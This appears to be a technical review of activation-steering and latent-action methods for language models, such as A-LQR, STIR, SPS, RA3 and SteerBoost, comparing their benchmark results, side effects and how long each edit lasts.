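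The formula for $K_k$ is optimal when the full deviation follows the assumed linear rule. A-LQR uses only the deviation along one feature direction and measures it from a target that moves with the activation. Its edits therefore approximate the optimal ones, and experiments are needed to measure how useful they are.

Skifstad and colleagues compute $K_k$ once, around average activations, and reuse it for every token. This works only if each layer responds to small changes in a similar way across activations. They compared the main directions of these responses in Gemma-2-2B on a scale from 0 to 1. Similarity reached about 0.8 in early and late layers but only about 0.5 in intermediate layers, even for prompts about the same concept. The approximation is therefore weakest in the intermediate layers, where many steering methods work best.

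The toxicity experiments compared A-LQR with several earlier methods over five runs of 1,000 prompts. S-PID, a simpler feedback controller built for the same study, has the same targets. It uses the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change, but doesn't predict what later layers will do.

| Toxic continuations | Unedited | Best earlier method | S-PID | A-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
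| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16% | 0.50% | 0.80% | 0.18% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14% | 0.56% | 0.66% | 0.12% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26% | 0.16% | 0.60% | 0.12% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 3.72% | 1.62% | 0.28% | 0.22% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5.64% | 2.44% | 2.32% | 1.12% |

A-LQR has the lowest rate in every row, but some margins are tiny. For Qwen-2.5-14B, rates of 0.12% and 0.16% mean 6 and 8 toxic continuations out of 5,000. Skifstad and colleagues describe the reductions as roughly 30-fold to more than 50-fold, but the figures for these five models range from 5-fold to 43-fold.

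The comparison with S-PID is the best evidence for planning across layers, because both controllers aim at the same targets. A-LQR's advantage is clear on Llama-3-8B and small on Qwen-2.5-32B. On Llama-3.2-1B both reduced toxicity to 0.04%, but S-PID's text had a perplexity of 192, compared with 12 for A-LQR. High perplexity means that another language model assigns the text low probability, so S-PID, the simpler controller, had probably made the text incoherent.

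TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, scored here by multiplying the rate of truthful answers by the rate of informative ones. A-LQR raised the score of Qwen-2.5-14B from 53.17% to 76.28%, while the best baseline reached 71.56%. On Llama-3-8B, A-LQR scored 63.63%, a negligible lead over S-PID's 62.99%. The truthfulness edits also lowered the MMLU scores of both Qwen-2.5-14B and Qwen-2.5-32B by about 7 points.

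A-LQR needs no gradient training, but the user has to choose the target strength and penalty weights for each use. Computing the layers' linear approximations takes a lot of graphics memory, and storing the $K_k$ matrices takes more. But for a single fixed concept, the formula needs only the product $K_k v_k$, which is one vector per layer.

### When repeated choices form a lasting action

A temporally extended action has to persist across tokens, end according to a rule, and still work when actions are combined in a new order, so choosing an edit at every token does not by itself produce one.

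| Method | Reads the current activation | What stays the same during an answer | Rule for ending one action and starting another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control Reinforcement Learning | Yes | Policy and edit strength | None; a new choice at each token |
| MISVO | No | List of vectors, one per position | None; each vector lasts one position |
| A-LQR | Yes | Targets and control formula | None; the formula applies throughout |

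A-LQR comes closest to a held linear controller, because it uses the same rule to produce its edits throughout an answer. However, it has no way to switch from one goal to another. It can steer towards truthfulness for an entire answer, but nobody has shown that it can use such goals as steps in a longer task.

MISVO's vectors could work together as a plan, since the search fits them all to one final reward. For example, several neighbouring vectors might jointly produce a useful phrase. But the vectors are tied to one prompt and to particular positions, and Entesari and colleagues do not test whether a group of them has the same effect in other prompts or at other positions.

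The policy in *Control Reinforcement Learning* has no memory, so it repeats a feature whenever that feature scores highest at neighbouring activations. A long run of the same feature would therefore not establish that the model is pursuing a subgoal, because the same run could occur when the text stays on one topic.

Long runs also occur by chance when a policy favours a few features. If a policy independently chose the same feature with 90% probability at each token, runs of that feature would last ten tokens on average. The entropy that Cho and colleagues report measures how widely the policy spreads its choices, but does not depend on their order. The sequences AAAABBBB and ABABABAB have the same entropy, but only the first has long runs.

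Comparing the real runs with shuffled ones would show whether choices cluster in time, but clustering would not establish that they follow a common plan. A stronger test would be to pick a feature at the start of a subtask, such as one calculation in a mathematics problem, and hold it until the subtask ends. If holding the feature worked as well as choosing a new one at each token, and the feature had the same effect in other problems, it would behave like a reusable action. Cho and colleagues report neither test.

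## Language-model experiments with actions that span several tokens

Some methods for language models make an edit, or another kind of latent choice, for each stage of reasoning rather than for each token. A stage might be a paragraph of a solution or a few lines of a program.

### When one vector suits only part of a solution

A written solution to a mathematics problem moves between activities such as trying approaches, calculating and checking. The persistent states that Harrasse and colleagues found in tuned models roughly correspond to these activities. A steering vector applied throughout the solution pushes the model in the same direction during every activity. Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Internalizing LLM Reasoning via Discovery and Replay of Latent Actions* that a vector that suppresses needless checking at one stage may also suppress necessary checking later.

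Averages can hide this harm. Suppose the ideal edit along some direction is +1 while the model explores and −1 while it checks, and the model spends 80% of its sentences exploring. The constant edit with the lowest average squared error is then +0.6. Compared with no edit, it reduces the squared error from 1 to 0.16 during exploration but raises it from 1 to 2.56 during checking. The average falls from 1 to 0.64, so the edit looks useful even though it makes checking worse, and one missed mistake can ruin an answer.

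A linear controller could sometimes reverse the direction of its edit at the right moment without switching. Switching is necessary when the right edit depends on information that the current activation does not encode linearly, or on a choice the controller has already made.

### Replaying the difference between good and bad attempts

The method of Shi and colleagues, STIR, builds a library of steering vectors from a model's own attempts at training problems. The model solves each problem several times, and each attempt $Y$ receives the reward

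$$R(Y) = \mathbb{1}[Y \text{ is correct}] - \eta\,\frac{\text{length}(Y)}{L_{\max}}$$

which favours short correct solutions. STIR then compares the attempts at each paragraph break. At the $m$-th break, it averages the activations from high-reward attempts and those from low-reward attempts, and stores the difference:

$$v_m = \mu_m^+ - \mu_m^-$$

This applies the same contrastive recipe separately at each stage of each problem. Matching attempts by paragraph number is crude because the third paragraph of one solution may set up an equation while the third paragraph of another checks the answer. The difference can therefore reflect the topic as well as the quality of the reasoning.

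STIR stores each vector in the library with the low-reward average $\mu_m^-$ as its key, so that it can retrieve the vector when the model is in a similar state. The high-reward average $\mu_m^+$ becomes an "anchor", a key linked to no edit. A selection step then keeps a limited number of entries with large reward gains and dissimilar keys.

When the model solves a new problem, STIR acts only at paragraph breaks, as follows:

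1. It retrieves the entries whose keys are closest to the current activation. If an anchor dominates, it leaves the model alone.
2. Otherwise, it tries out the best few vectors for a handful of tokens and measures how much each one raises the model's average log-probability for the text it produces.
3. It combines this gain with the retrieval score. If the best total is too low, it does nothing. If not, it adds the winning vector, with a strength that grows with the score.

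The preview measures the model's confidence, so a vector that makes the model more certain of a mistake would also score well. The preview should have little influence under the settings that Shi and colleagues list, which give the retrieval score a weight of 2 and the preview a weight of 0.1. With these weights, a retrieval score that is 0.05 higher offsets a preview score that is one nat per token lower. Yet removing the preview lowered accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, from 88.0% to 81.0%, below the 85.2% of ordinary decoding. The experiments may have used other weights, since the appendix gives two different values for several settings, including the number of attempts per problem (8 or 64).

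Shi and colleagues also do not specify how long an edit lasts. They call the vectors impulses and generate the next segment from the edited activation, which could mean that they add a vector once at the paragraph break or repeatedly until the next break. Even a single addition could influence the whole paragraph through attention.

STIR was tested on four models and six benchmarks: three sets of competition mathematics (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023), MATH-500, and two sets of multiple-choice science questions. SEAL, an earlier method, serves as the example of fixed steering.

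| Average accuracy | Ordinary decoding | SEAL | Self-consistency | STIR | Tokens, ordinary → STIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 51.9% | 45.2% | 55.9% | 53.7% | 6,006 → 5,926 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 70.9% | 72.7% | 74.5% | 77.7% | 4,969 → 4,404 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct 3B | 45.9% | 45.2% | 45.2% | 53.4% | 1,359 → 875 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct 7B | 54.0% | 56.4% | 55.3% | 59.4% | 920 → 710 |

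STIR beat both ordinary decoding and the fixed vector in every row, but most of the improvement comes from very few problems. The AIME scores move in steps of 5 points and the AMC scores in steps of 3.3, which is consistent with test sets of 20 and 30 problems, and the average weights all benchmarks equally. For Qwen2.5 3B, nine extra correct answers on these three small sets account for about 85% of the 7.5-point gain. On MATH-500, STIR gained 1.0 to 2.8 points over ordinary decoding.

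SEAL's fixed vector did better than STIR on MATH-500 in both Qwen2.5 models, scoring 70.0% against 67.5% in one and 80.0% against 75.5% in the other. This comparison is uncertain because SEAL may have been tested on a smaller sample. All twelve of its scores on the three larger benchmarks are whole percentages, unlike most of the other methods' scores. The results therefore give only moderate support to the idea that a vector must change with the stage of reasoning.

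STIR is sensitive to the strength of its edits. Raising their scale from 0.75 to 1.0 lowered average accuracy in all four models and left three of them below ordinary decoding. Accuracy also depends on STIR's ability to abstain from editing. Removing the anchors that allow this lowered the 7B DeepSeek model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 88.0% to 85.8%, almost the same as with no edits.

### Holding a vector until the reasoning step ends

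Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance*, describe SPS, a method whose actions have a clearer duration. SPS is designed to make several attempts at a problem follow different productive paths. Like STIR, it treats each stretch of text between blank lines as a reasoning step.

To find the edits, the researchers had a model solve 200 mathematics problems and measured its uncertainty at the start of each step by the entropy of its next-token distribution. At the fifth of these points where it was most uncertain, the model wrote 32 alternative next steps. GPT-5.6, a language model from OpenAI, then judged which of them made progress. Two doctoral students reviewed 200 of these judgements and both accepted 86.5%, although they could see the judge's reasons, which may have swayed them.

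For each productive step $a$, SPS computes a direction

$$\delta_a = z_a - \mu^-$$

where $z_a$ is the average activation over the words of that step and $\mu^-$ is the average for unproductive steps from the same starting point. Because all the alternatives continue the same text, the topic largely cancels out. This is an advantage over STIR's comparison of whole attempts by paragraph number.

SPS then clusters the starting points into eight or ten regions, depending on the model, and the directions within each region into four to eight vectors of length 1. When the model later solves a new problem, SPS checks its uncertainty at each step boundary. If the uncertainty is low, SPS makes no edit. If it is high, SPS finds the nearest region, draws one of that region's vectors at random, and adds it at every token until the step ends:

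$$\tilde h_j = h_j + \alpha d \qquad \text{for every token } j \text{ of the step}$$

The vector $d$ and the strength $\alpha$ (between 0.5 and 1) stay constant within the step. The edit ends when the frozen model writes a blank line, so an edit that made the model write longer paragraphs would also last longer.

The researchers tested SPS on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Pass@1 is the average accuracy of a single attempt, and Pass@4 is the share of problems a model solves at least once in four attempts. The strongest baselines were ETT, which samples more randomly at uncertain tokens, and LED, which draws on the less certain predictions of intermediate layers. The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

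| Model | Pass@1, ordinary → SPS | Pass@4, ordinary | Pass@4, best baseline | Pass@4, SPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 49.1% → 53.1% | 61.1% | 65.0% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 65.9% → 69.7% | 72.4% | 75.6% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 67.6% → 71.0% | 75.2% | 79.0% | 81.9% |
| Qwen3 14B | 70.6% → 74.6% | 78.6% | 81.3% | 84.4% |

Most of the gain comes from three of the six benchmarks, which have only 30 problems each. STIR's gain also came mostly from small sets. The most convincing result is on OlympiadBench, which has 675 problems, where SPS raised Pass@4 by about 3 points in all four models. Pass@4 counts a problem as solved if any of four attempts is correct, so a user without a reliable way to identify the correct attempt would gain less.

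The vectors also helped outside mathematics. In the smallest model, Pass@4 rose from 59.6% to 66.2% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 47.3% to 50.9% on a coding benchmark. Because the vectors still work in unfamiliar tasks, they pass part of the reuse test for temporally extended actions. But they stand for something like "make progress here", which is much less specific than "go to red", and SPS draws them at random instead of choosing one to fit a plan.

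The researchers did not compare SPS with a single fixed vector, so the size of its advantage over fixed steering is unknown. In the closest test, they shuffled the regions so that the model received vectors meant for other states. This lowered average Pass@4 over nine benchmarks by up to 5% relative, the largest drop of any change they tried. Matching the vector to the state therefore seems to matter.

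A random vector of the same size would also have been a useful control, because the edits look small. An activation in the 4B model has about 2,500 numbers. If a typical one had a magnitude of 1, the activation would have a length of about 50, and the edit would change it by at most 2%. Small changes can still alter which word the model samples when it is uncertain, which changes the text that follows. Some of the Pass@4 gain might therefore come from disturbing the activations in any direction, although the higher Pass@1 suggests that the chosen directions help.

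Neither STIR's experiments nor those on SPS vary how long an edit lasts. Drawing a new vector at every token, or keeping one for three steps, would show whether a paragraph is a good length for an action. The gains could therefore come entirely from choosing good moments and good vectors.

### Timing from a tuned model

Blank lines and entropy thresholds are rough guides to when a model should change its approach. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff and others (2025) took the timing from a model already tuned for reasoning. They used its activations to identify recurring kinds of reasoning step without predefined labels, and found steering vectors that produce the corresponding behaviours in a base model. As the base model wrote a solution, they used the tuned model's activations to choose the next behaviour and added the matching vector to the base model's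 activations.

This hybrid recovered up to 91% of the gap between base and tuned models on GSM8K and MATH-500 while editing only 12% of tokens and leaving the base model's weights unchanged. For example, if a base model scored 50% and its tuned counterpart 80%, recovering 91% of the gap would mean a score of about 77%.

The result is good evidence that a base model can carry out many of the steps that a tuned model uses. It is no evidence that the base model can select the right step at the right time, because the tuned model does the selecting. In terms of options, the base model supplies the policy within a step, and the tuned model chooses the step and signals when to change it. In the colour-visiting experiment with labels, the experimenter did what the tuned model does here. A self-contained controller would have to learn the timing from data or rewards.

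### Latent actions with a separate choice at every token

Other researchers add a latent action to the language model itself and train the model, or new modules inside it, to respond to that action. In *OLLM*, Sharma, Hoffmann and Namboodiri (2026) call their latent choices options, but each one lasts for a single token. They froze a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and trained three additional networks, which make up 1.56% of the parameters. An encoder takes the correct next token as input and assigns it one of ten codes. A decoder turns the code and the current activation into an edit just before the output layer. A policy learns to predict the encoder's code without access to the next token.

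OLLM reached about 70% on a set of olympiad mathematics problems when given the best code at every step, compared with 51% for the same model fine-tuned with LoRA. The 70% is a ceiling for a perfect policy. Finding the best code requires knowing the right continuation, and a choice among ten codes can convey up to 2.3 nats per token, or about 1,150 nats over 500 tokens. With that much information, a model can score well without having learned to find the right continuation itself. Sharma and colleagues expect the small set of codes to make reinforcement learning more efficient, but leave those experiments to future work.

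*Controlling Multimodal Conversational Agents with Coverage-Enhanced Latent Actions* (Li, Lang and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train agents that converse about images, either in the role of a character or with a particular user in mind. A "language world model" predicts the next token from the conversation and one of 128 codes. During its training, another network infers each code from the token that actually follows. A policy then learns to choose codes without seeing that token. Reinforcement learning adjusts only the policy and keeps the world model frozen, as internal RL does with the base model.

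Pairs of images and text are scarce, so codes learned from them alone might not cover enough kinds of conversation. Li and colleagues therefore also use ordinary text. They train a projector to estimate, from a text's embedding, what the embedding would be if the text came with an image. A second projector maps the estimate back to a text-only embedding, and training penalises any difference from the original. When they left out the text-only data, the average score of the 3B model fell from 0.893 to 0.865.

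A language model assigned these scores by rating each response relative to a reference answer. Reinforcement learning over codes beat reinforcement learning over tokens in 29 of 32 comparisons, which covered two model sizes, four learning algorithms and four test sets. With GRPO, using codes instead of tokens raised the average score from 0.831 to 0.893 in the 3B model and from 0.863 to 0.885 in the 7B model. It also made responses more varied during training, which helps exploration. Some of the advantage could come from the large amount of text and images used to build the codes rather than from having fewer choices.

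A response of 200 tokens still requires 200 choices. Choosing among 128 codes instead of about 152,000 tokens reduces the logarithm of the number of possible sequences by 59%, from about 2,390 nats to 970. If each code lasted ten tokens, the figure would be 97 nats. Li and colleagues' method therefore makes exploration easier but does not shorten the credit assignment problem. The researchers also acknowledge that nobody yet knows what the codes mean.

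### Comments that cover several lines

In *Learning to Reason as Action Abstractions with Scalable Mid-Training RL*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write programs using latent actions that can span several lines of code. In their method, RA3, the latent actions are short comments in the code. Before each line, the model either starts a new comment or continues under the old one. For example, the comment "breadth-first search" can cover the several lines that implement the search.

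The statistical model behind RA3 closely resembles the metacontroller's. The latent action $z_t$ follows the distribution

$$p(z_t \mid z_{t-1}) = \alpha\,\delta_{z_{t-1}}(z_t) + (1-\alpha)\,U(z_t)$$

where $\delta$ puts all its probability on the previous latent and $U$ spreads it evenly over all latents. With probability $\alpha$ the old choice stays, and otherwise a new one comes from a distribution that ignores the old one. The expert recordings here are programs from the internet and some synthetic code.

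Training alternates between two stages. In one, the part of the model that predicts code stays fixed, and reinforcement learning looks for comments that make the expert's next lines more probable. It maximises

$$\sum_t \Big(\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, z_t) - c\,\mathbb{1}[\text{new comment at line } t]\Big)$$

where $a_t$ is a line of code, $s_t$ the program so far and $c$ the price of a new comment. In the other stage, the model trains on the programs with these comments added.

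Suppose a comment raises the log-probability term by 0.02 on each of the next five lines, for a total gain of 0.10. This exceeds the penalty of 0.05 per comment used in the main experiments, but not a penalty of 0.2. Zhang, Yu and colleagues found that the model's behaviour depends on the penalty in the same way. When the penalty was very low, the model wrote a comment before nearly every line, and at 0.2 it stopped writing comments altogether. At 0.05 it started a new comment at fewer than 40% of lines, so each comment covered more than 2.5 lines on average. The metacontroller, in contrast, learned sparse switching without a penalty on each switch.

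The average covers four sets of programming problems, with one attempt at each. The middle column shows results for ordinary next-token training on the same programs without the added comments.

| Model | Before training | Next-token training | RA3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.3% | 25.3% | 29.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 37.9% | 41.7% | 46.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.0% | 47.7% | 48.9% |

RA3 outperformed ordinary training by more than 4 points in both small models but by only 1.2 points in the largest. Models trained with RA3 also improved faster in later reinforcement learning and reached higher scores.

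The results do not establish that these gains came from how long each comment stays in effect. A model that writes comments also produces more reasoning text before the code, which can help even if each comment concerns only the next line. Old comments also stay in the program, where the model can attend to all of them. When the model writes no new comment, it therefore did not need one, but the latest comment may no longer govern what it writes.

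Zhang, Yu and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to prefer lasting actions. For policy iteration, an idealised learning method, they bound the number of iterations by a quantity proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1-\bar\gamma}, \qquad \bar\gamma = \sup_{s,z}\,\mathbb{E}[\gamma^\tau \mid s,z]$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount applied to rewards at each step and $\tau$ is the number of steps an action lasts. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor is 100 for single steps and about 20 if every action lasts five steps. But $\bar\gamma$ takes the worst case over all actions and states, so a single action that lasts one step brings the factor back to 100. RA3 allows such actions, since a comment may cover only one line. The theory also assumes a small set of latent actions, whereas the number of possible 16-token comments is enormous. It gives a motivation for the method more than an explanation of its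 results.

### Is freezing necessary?

In the colour-visiting tasks, training the base model together with the metacontroller made the gate open only once per episode. RA3, however, updates the language model's own weights and still produces comments that last for a few lines, so freezing the base model is not a general requirement for learning lasting actions.

Several features of RA3 may serve the same purpose as freezing did for the metacontroller. The code predictor is temporarily frozen while the model searches for comments. A comment has at most 16 tokens, so it cannot describe a long program in detail, and each choice receives credit only for the next five lines. The comments also consist of ordinary words. The model already associates "breadth-first search" with certain code before this training begins, whereas a metacontroller's codes acquire meaning only through training.

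These differences make it hard to apply the conclusion to activation edits. A jointly trained model with continuous codes might still collapse to one code per answer, as the colour-visiting models did. One could test this directly by running RA3 with the language model frozen throughout, or by limiting how long the jointly trained metacontroller receives credit for a code.

Freezing alone does not produce lasting actions. OLLM's backbone is frozen, but its design requires the codes to change at every token. Li and colleagues freeze their world model during reinforcement learning to keep the meaning of the codes stable while the policy learns to use them. This benefit applies whether or not the codes last, so it may be the more general reason to freeze part of the system.

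### What activation edits add over text

Text can also direct a language model one stage at a time. MetaCtrl (2026) inserts short text prompts at paragraph boundaries, where STIR and SPS also act, so choosing a new instruction for each stage of reasoning does not require access to activations. Text also has the advantages that people can read it and that a pretrained model can already respond to instructions such as "check the last equation".

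Activation edits offer finer control than written instructions because a controller can vary their strength continuously and remove them at an exact token. They also take up no space in the context. A written instruction can keep influencing the model after it is no longer needed, unless the controller deletes it or adds another that cancels it. Removing an edit may not end all of its influence either, because the tokens generated under it remain in the context.

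The available comparisons favour activation edits, but they test weak forms of text control. In the SPS experiments, DIPPER gave each attempt one of seven general instructions, such as "Answer this question as a scientist would". DIPPER changed average Pass@4 on the mathematics benchmarks by less than a point in every model. In the STIR experiments, Self-Discover, which has the model plan a structure for its reasoning, scored below ordinary decoding in three of four models. Neither method changes its instruction when the solution enters a new stage.

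A fair comparison would intervene at the same moments and vary only the form of the intervention. At each uncertain boundary, one version of SPS would add its vector, and another would insert a short sentence describing the same kind of progress. The earlier grid experiment by Okcu and colleagues gives some reason to expect text to do well, since one sentence changed the model's choice far more often than a steering vector did. RA3 is further evidence for text, because its comments are in effect short prompts that the model has learned to write for itself.

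### Which methods learn when to stop

| Method | Base model | One choice lasts | What allows a new choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| STIR | Frozen | Unspecified, at a paragraph break | The next paragraph break |
| SPS | Frozen | One reasoning step | A blank line |
| OLLM | Frozen | One token | Every token |
| Coverage-enhanced latent actions | World model trained, then frozen for reinforcement learning | One token | Every token |
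| RA3 | Trained | One or more lines of code | A learned decision before each line |

Only RA3 learns both an action that spans several tokens and when to end it. STIR and SPS rely on punctuation for the timing, and the hybrid of Venhoff and others relies on a second model that has already learned it. However, RA3 makes its decision in text and changes the base model.

At language-model scale, none of these methods combines all four parts of the metacontroller's design: a frozen model, edits discovered without labels, a learned switch and internal RL. Li and colleagues come closest on internal RL, because they train a policy to choose codes for a frozen model, and RA3 comes closest on the switch. To combine the two approaches, researchers would have to keep each of Li and colleagues' codes active for many tokens and train a gate to replace it.

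## Tests of reliability and side effects

A controller's edits can have side effects that its score on its own task does not measure. For example, a vector that makes a model mention a topic may also make its answers less relevant or make it worse at mathematics. The broad tests of such side effects were done on language models and mostly use one edit for a whole answer, so they are only indirect evidence about controllers that hold an edit for a time and then replace it.

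### Edits compared with prompts

AxBench (Wu and others, 2025) compares activation edits with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts. A language model gives each response three scores from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, addressing the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is their harmonic mean, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero. The model's scores had a correlation of 0.58 with people's scores, about the same as the correlation between different people's scores (0.57).

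According to the subtitle of the AxBench paper, even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders. Zhu and Zhu (2026) similarly report in *One Token Can Be Enough* that, in several earlier comparisons, prompting remained competitive with common steering methods and sometimes beat them when text quality was also considered.

Newer activation edits have overtaken prompting on AxBench, but AxBench measures few side effects. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a broader test, SteerScope, in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*. They compared 19 ways of editing activations with two kinds of prompt and two kinds of fine-tuning, on instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They used eleven measures of side effects: relevance, fluency, language understanding, knowledge, mathematics, exact instruction following, truthfulness, two forms of social bias, compliance with harmful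 requests and refusal of harmless ones.

In both models, any activation edit that expressed the concept more strongly than a prompt written for that concept also caused larger average losses. The table shows some of the 9B model's results on 50 concepts and English instructions. All changes are on the 0-to-2 scale.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Gain in overall score |
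|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.03 |
| Fixed instruction naming the concept | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 | 0.98 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.18 |
| HyperSteer | 1.25 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Difference of means, random labels | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

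A-PSR edits every layer and learns to imitate the effect of a prompt, with a strength that depends on the current activation. HyperSteer generates its vectors with a hypernetwork, as the metacontroller's decoder generates matrices. Both worked far better than the simple difference of means. For most of the effective edits, relevance was the larger of the two losses.

A-PSR expressed the concept more strongly than the written prompt did, but its side-effect scores worsened by an average of 12% of each measure's range. Neither method is better on both counts, and a user who needs a strong effect might accept the loss. Prompts can also do harm. The fixed instruction, which tells the model to include the concept even when it is unrelated to the question, reduced relevance more than A-PSR did.

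Yang and colleagues checked whether their conclusion depends on weighting the eleven measures equally. They drew a million random sets of weights, and in more than 99.8% of them no method beat the written prompt on both counts. When a few measures carried most of the weight, that share fell to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger.

Every edit with a strong effect also had side effects. Some weak edits improved unrelated scores, such as the smaller model's score on the knowledge test MMLU, but reversing their direction removed the improvement or turned it into a loss. These changes probably reflect a link between the concept and the tested ability rather than general damage.

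The losses also grew when the prompts differed from those used to learn the edit, an increase that a test of the intended effect alone would not detect. In the smaller model, the difference of means expressed concepts about equally well in English and in four other languages, but its loss of relevance rose from 0.27 to 0.61 and its loss of fluency from 0.26 to 0.58.

Prompting does not always have fewer side effects, either. In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) used prompts and edits to make Gemma 2 2B less toxic, then had two language models compare the answers with unedited ones. The prompted answers won 42% and 46% of comparisons, while answers with the edit applied to a random fifth of tokens won 51% and 53%. The prompt may have been at a disadvantage, because the paper describes its models as base models, which usually follow instructions less well than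 tuned ones. In Zhu and Zhu's tests, prompting worked well for sentiment and politeness, while edits gave stronger control over safety and over an answer format that differed from the model's usual one.

### Predicting success from the first tokens

An edit's strength is hard to set because the useful range varies from case to case. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, measured this range with 1.42 million generated answers. The answers covered 150 concepts, 50 prompts, three small models and two kinds of steering vector, one tested at 45 strengths and the other at 18. A language model labelled each answer as under-steered (the concept is missing), successful or over-steered (the answer no longer makes sense). Its labels agreed well with human labels on a sample of 600 answers.

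As steering strength increases, the result changes from under-steering to success and then to over-steering. Some concepts can be steered successfully across a wide range of strengths, while others go almost directly from under-steering to over-steering. Averaged over all strengths, only 11% to 23% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model and the type of vector.

Fan and colleagues then trained a classifier, SteerBoost, to predict the outcome before the model has written the full answer:

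1. The edited model writes the first six tokens.
2. The unedited model processes the prompt and those same six tokens.
3. The method compares the two sets of activations at several tokens and layers. Two of the most useful features are the angle between the edited activation and the steering vector, and the angle between the change in activation and the steering vector.
4. An ensemble of decision trees predicts one of the three outcomes.

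Accuracy here is measured by macro-F1, which combines missed cases with false alarms, counts each outcome equally, and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. For difference-of-means vectors, SteerBoost scored about 0.80 on new combinations of familiar concepts and prompts, and about 0.72 on 30 unfamiliar concepts. For vectors taken from linear probes, the scores on unfamiliar concepts were 0.65 to 0.69.

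The classifier identified 87% to 93% of over-steering cases, which were the easiest to predict, but mistook 20% to 37% of successful attempts for under-steering. Part of its accuracy probably comes from having the strength of the edit as an input. But it still worked to some extent when the researchers removed such inputs and tested it on the other type of vector, so the activations carry useful information too.

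To choose a strength, SteerBoost ranks the candidates by their predicted chance of success. The model then writes full answers for the best candidates, in order, until one succeeds. With up to 20 full answers, this search reached about 98% of the success rate of trying every strength while generating about 11% as many tokens. The search still needs a judge that can recognise a successful answer.

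More than three quarters of the classifier's feature importance came from the first two tokens. A controller that keeps each edit in place until it switches to another could make the same prediction just after each switch, and weaken or replace an edit that seems likely to fail. Fan and colleagues tested only one vector per answer, so it is unclear whether the prediction would work when earlier edits have shaped the text.

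### When to extract a steering signal

How well an edit works also depends on when researchers record the activations. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, compared sources of steering vectors, using the same methods of building a vector and the same search over layers and strengths for each source. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 20 target behaviours, such as mentioning cats, using many emoji or refusing a request.

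An emoji vector, for example, could come from activations recorded on an instruction to use emoji, an answer full of emoji, or both together. The activation used was either the last token's or the mean over all tokens.

| Source text | Success with last token | Success with mean |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| Instruction, question and answer | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Answer only | 21.6% | 19.8% |

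The best source contains no example of the behaviour. Its last token comes after the model has processed the instruction but just before it starts to answer, which Ye and colleagues call an execution-boundary state. These scores use the best layer and strength for each source, which biases them upward, but the best source still beat the mean over answers when the researchers chose the settings on separate questions.

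Preparing an answer is easier to separate from giving it in sixteen tasks that each have a single short answer. A model asked for the opposite of "big" must prepare the answer before it writes "small", and has nothing left to prepare afterwards. Vectors taken from just before the answer steered the model far better than vectors taken from text that included it. As in the probing experiments, activations that make a behaviour easy to detect can still be a poor source of vectors for controlling it.

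The activation before an answer also contains much information about the local wording. Ye and colleagues removed some of it by subtraction. Suppose a prompt has established that answers should mention dogs, and the current answer breaks off after "I feel less stressed with my". They record the activation at that point, then subtract the activation for the same question and unfinished answer without the earlier material about dogs. The difference mostly reflects the tendency to mention dogs. Compared with the ordinary contrast between positive and negative examples, this method with averaged vectors raised success from 60% to 86% in Gemma, from 35% to 55% in Llama and from 58% to 73% in Qwen.

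These results suggest that lasting edits should use activations recorded at the start of a subtask, before the model has carried it out. STIR already does something like this by reading activations at paragraph breaks, whereas SPS averages over the words of the reasoning step. Changing SPS to use the state just before each step would be a simple way to test this. The findings apply less directly to the metacontroller, which learns its matrices by gradient descent instead of copying recorded activations.

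### How a repeated edit could compound

An edit that works for one token may cause trouble when a controller applies it to hundreds. Suppose a vector makes emoji more likely. Once the model writes an emoji, that emoji becomes part of the context and makes another more likely even without the edit. The controller then adds the vector to an activation that already makes emoji more likely. After enough repetitions, the activations may lie outside the range that the researchers used to find the vector. In one of Fan and colleagues' examples of over-steering, the model answers "What is machine learning?" with a long string of emoji.

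Eshraghi and colleagues use a simple equation for how an edit's effect carries over. Leaving out random variation and measuring from the model's normal level, it is

$$s_{t+1} = \phi s_t + g m_t$$

where $s_t$ is how far the activation has moved towards the target behaviour, $\phi$ is the share of that movement that carries over to the next token, $g$ is the push from one edit, and $m_t$ is 1 if the controller applies the edit and 0 if it does not. Under a constant edit, the movement after $n$ tokens is

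$$s_n = g\,\frac{1-\phi^n}{1-\phi}$$

If each edit adds $g = 0.2$ and half the accumulated movement carries over to the next token, the total never exceeds 0.4. If 90% carries over, the total approaches 2, ten times the effect of a single edit. In that case, if the edit was learned from activations between −1 and 1, an activation starting at 0 would leave that range after seven tokens.

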